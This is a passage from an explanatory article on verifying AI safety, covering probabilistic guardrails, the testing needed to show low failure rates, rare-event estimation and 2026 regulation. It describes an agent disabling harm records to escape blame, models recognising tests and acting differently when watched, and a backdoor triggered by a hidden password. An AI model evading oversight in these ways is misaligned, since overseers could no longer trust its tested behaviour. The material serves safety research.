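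They tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent picks one of ten options up to 25 times, and a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but also earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to those of a guardrail that used the weighted average.

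The data may also not distinguish the theory that an action causes harm from the theory that it causes a record of harm, since both make the same predictions while the recording works. An agent could then avoid blame by disabling the recording. A guardrail that keeps both theories can block the first attempt to do so, provided that tampering is harm under the true theory.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, which is a strong assumption for theories about the whole world. Bengio and colleagues also list practical problems they have not solved. It is hard to compute the probabilities and to find the most cautious plausible theory. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

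### When acceptable outputs add up to harm

Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk for each action. If all 25 actions carry that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%.$$

To keep the total below 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.04%. A better guardrail would add up the risks of the actions it has allowed and stop the agent when the total reaches a fixed limit.

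Actions can also be harmless individually and harmful together. A judge that limits each bank transfer to \$1,000 will approve 50 transfers of \$900. A judge that tracks earlier transfers can limit the total, but someone has to think of that rule, and the agent must not have another account that the judge can't monitor. Making the agent halt, as Melo and colleagues require, gives the judge a final result to examine but doesn't make that result acceptable.

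### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Testing the whole system captures such combined effects, provided each trial covers a complete task. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident of a limit on $p$, a tester finds the value at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

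$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. A limit of one in a million therefore requires 3 million trials without a failure, and one in a billion requires 3 billion. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7. Seldonian algorithms also rely on statistical tests, though they usually aim for much looser limits.

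The amount of testing required is impractical for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. By the $3/n$ rule, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without any failure to show that the software meets the limit.

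Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing software improves its reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one military-style command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. A fix can also introduce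 a new fault, so earlier tests are weaker evidence about the repaired program. They conclude that no method then available could validate ultra-high dependability for complex software, even by combining several kinds of evidence.

Adding a second safeguard doesn't avoid the problem either, because its benefit depends on the two failing independently. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence at very low failure rates without the impractical amount of testing that the second safeguard was supposed to replace.

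Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because an answer takes seconds and thousands of copies can run at once. A large company could generate 3 million answers quickly, but judging them at a minute each would take about 25 person-years, so in practice another AI model does most of the judging. Agents are harder to test. If each task takes a day, 10,000 copies running at once would need 300 days to complete 3 million trials.

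### When tests differ from use

The $3/n$ rule is valid only under conditions that often don't hold for language models. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists four: the tests match real use, the outcomes are independent, the system stays the same and the judge of failures is accurate.

Suppose a model fails only on one type of request, which makes up one in 10 million messages during testing. If a new product attracts users who send it once in 1,000 messages, the failure rate rises 10,000-fold although the model hasn't changed. An attacker could send only requests of that type. Zhao therefore argues that a claim about reliability must specify the users and conditions it covers.

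Repeating prompts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a tester sends 3,000 different prompts 1,000 times each, that makes 3 million trials but only 3,000 independent prompts. If no trial fails, the tester can be confident only that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 reliably causes a failure. A judge that misses failures also weakens the result. If it detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$, and if it never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests set no limit on that kind.

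The inference fails if the system can recognise tests, because it could behave well in all 3 million trials and differently afterwards. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 identified traditional evaluations as tests almost 100% of the time and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

OpenAI reduced this problem by replaying real conversations. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a new one. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these replays as tests, so it apparently couldn't tell them from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4, the company recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across several models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly 10.

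The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which is least likely when the new model can do much more.

### Estimating rare failures

At a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour nobody saw during development is therefore likely to appear after release. Several research groups have recently looked for ways to estimate the probability of such rare failures with far fewer trials.

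A model that refuses a harmful request once may still answer it harmfully if asked many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models that developers had trained to refuse them. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The figures for the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, were 0.3% and 17.9%.

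To avoid generating 10,000 answers each time, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the altered model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} h(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}.$$

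If the altered model gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one in the estimate. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary rewording of a request sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

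Errors by the judge matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 attempts at each request it would have flagged at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead and don't need access to the model's internals. Their method climbs towards extreme behaviour in stages. It might keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, create variations of those, keep the most extreme tenth again, and so on. After three such stages, the remaining behaviour has a probability of about

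$$\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10}\times\tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

The method produced estimates with as few as 200 prompts, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the researchers measured excessively long and repetitive answers, not dangerous ones. The prompts also came from an artificial random process, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour.

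Other work examines still rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that on school mathematics problems whose numbers are varied, failures cluster on a small set of inputs, so testers can learn more by concentrating on those.

These methods make testing much more efficient, but they can miss a failure that gives no warning. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain 20-character password, prompts that are nearly right may produce normal answers, so a search that works by moving from bad behaviour to worse has nothing to guide it.

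### What developers must do before release

As of late 2026, laws in California, New York and the European Union focus on how developers assess and report risks. None requires a proof that a model is safe or sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophe partly in numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over \$1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe but doesn't specify what probability would be acceptable.

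New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further on checking by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

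The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closer to a quantified requirement. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, though it gives no numbers. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

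The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published up to 2025 mainly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and the company judges whether they are enough. OpenAI now also uses its forecasts of bad behaviour to inform release decisions, but its account of the method does not specify a failure rate that would stop a release.
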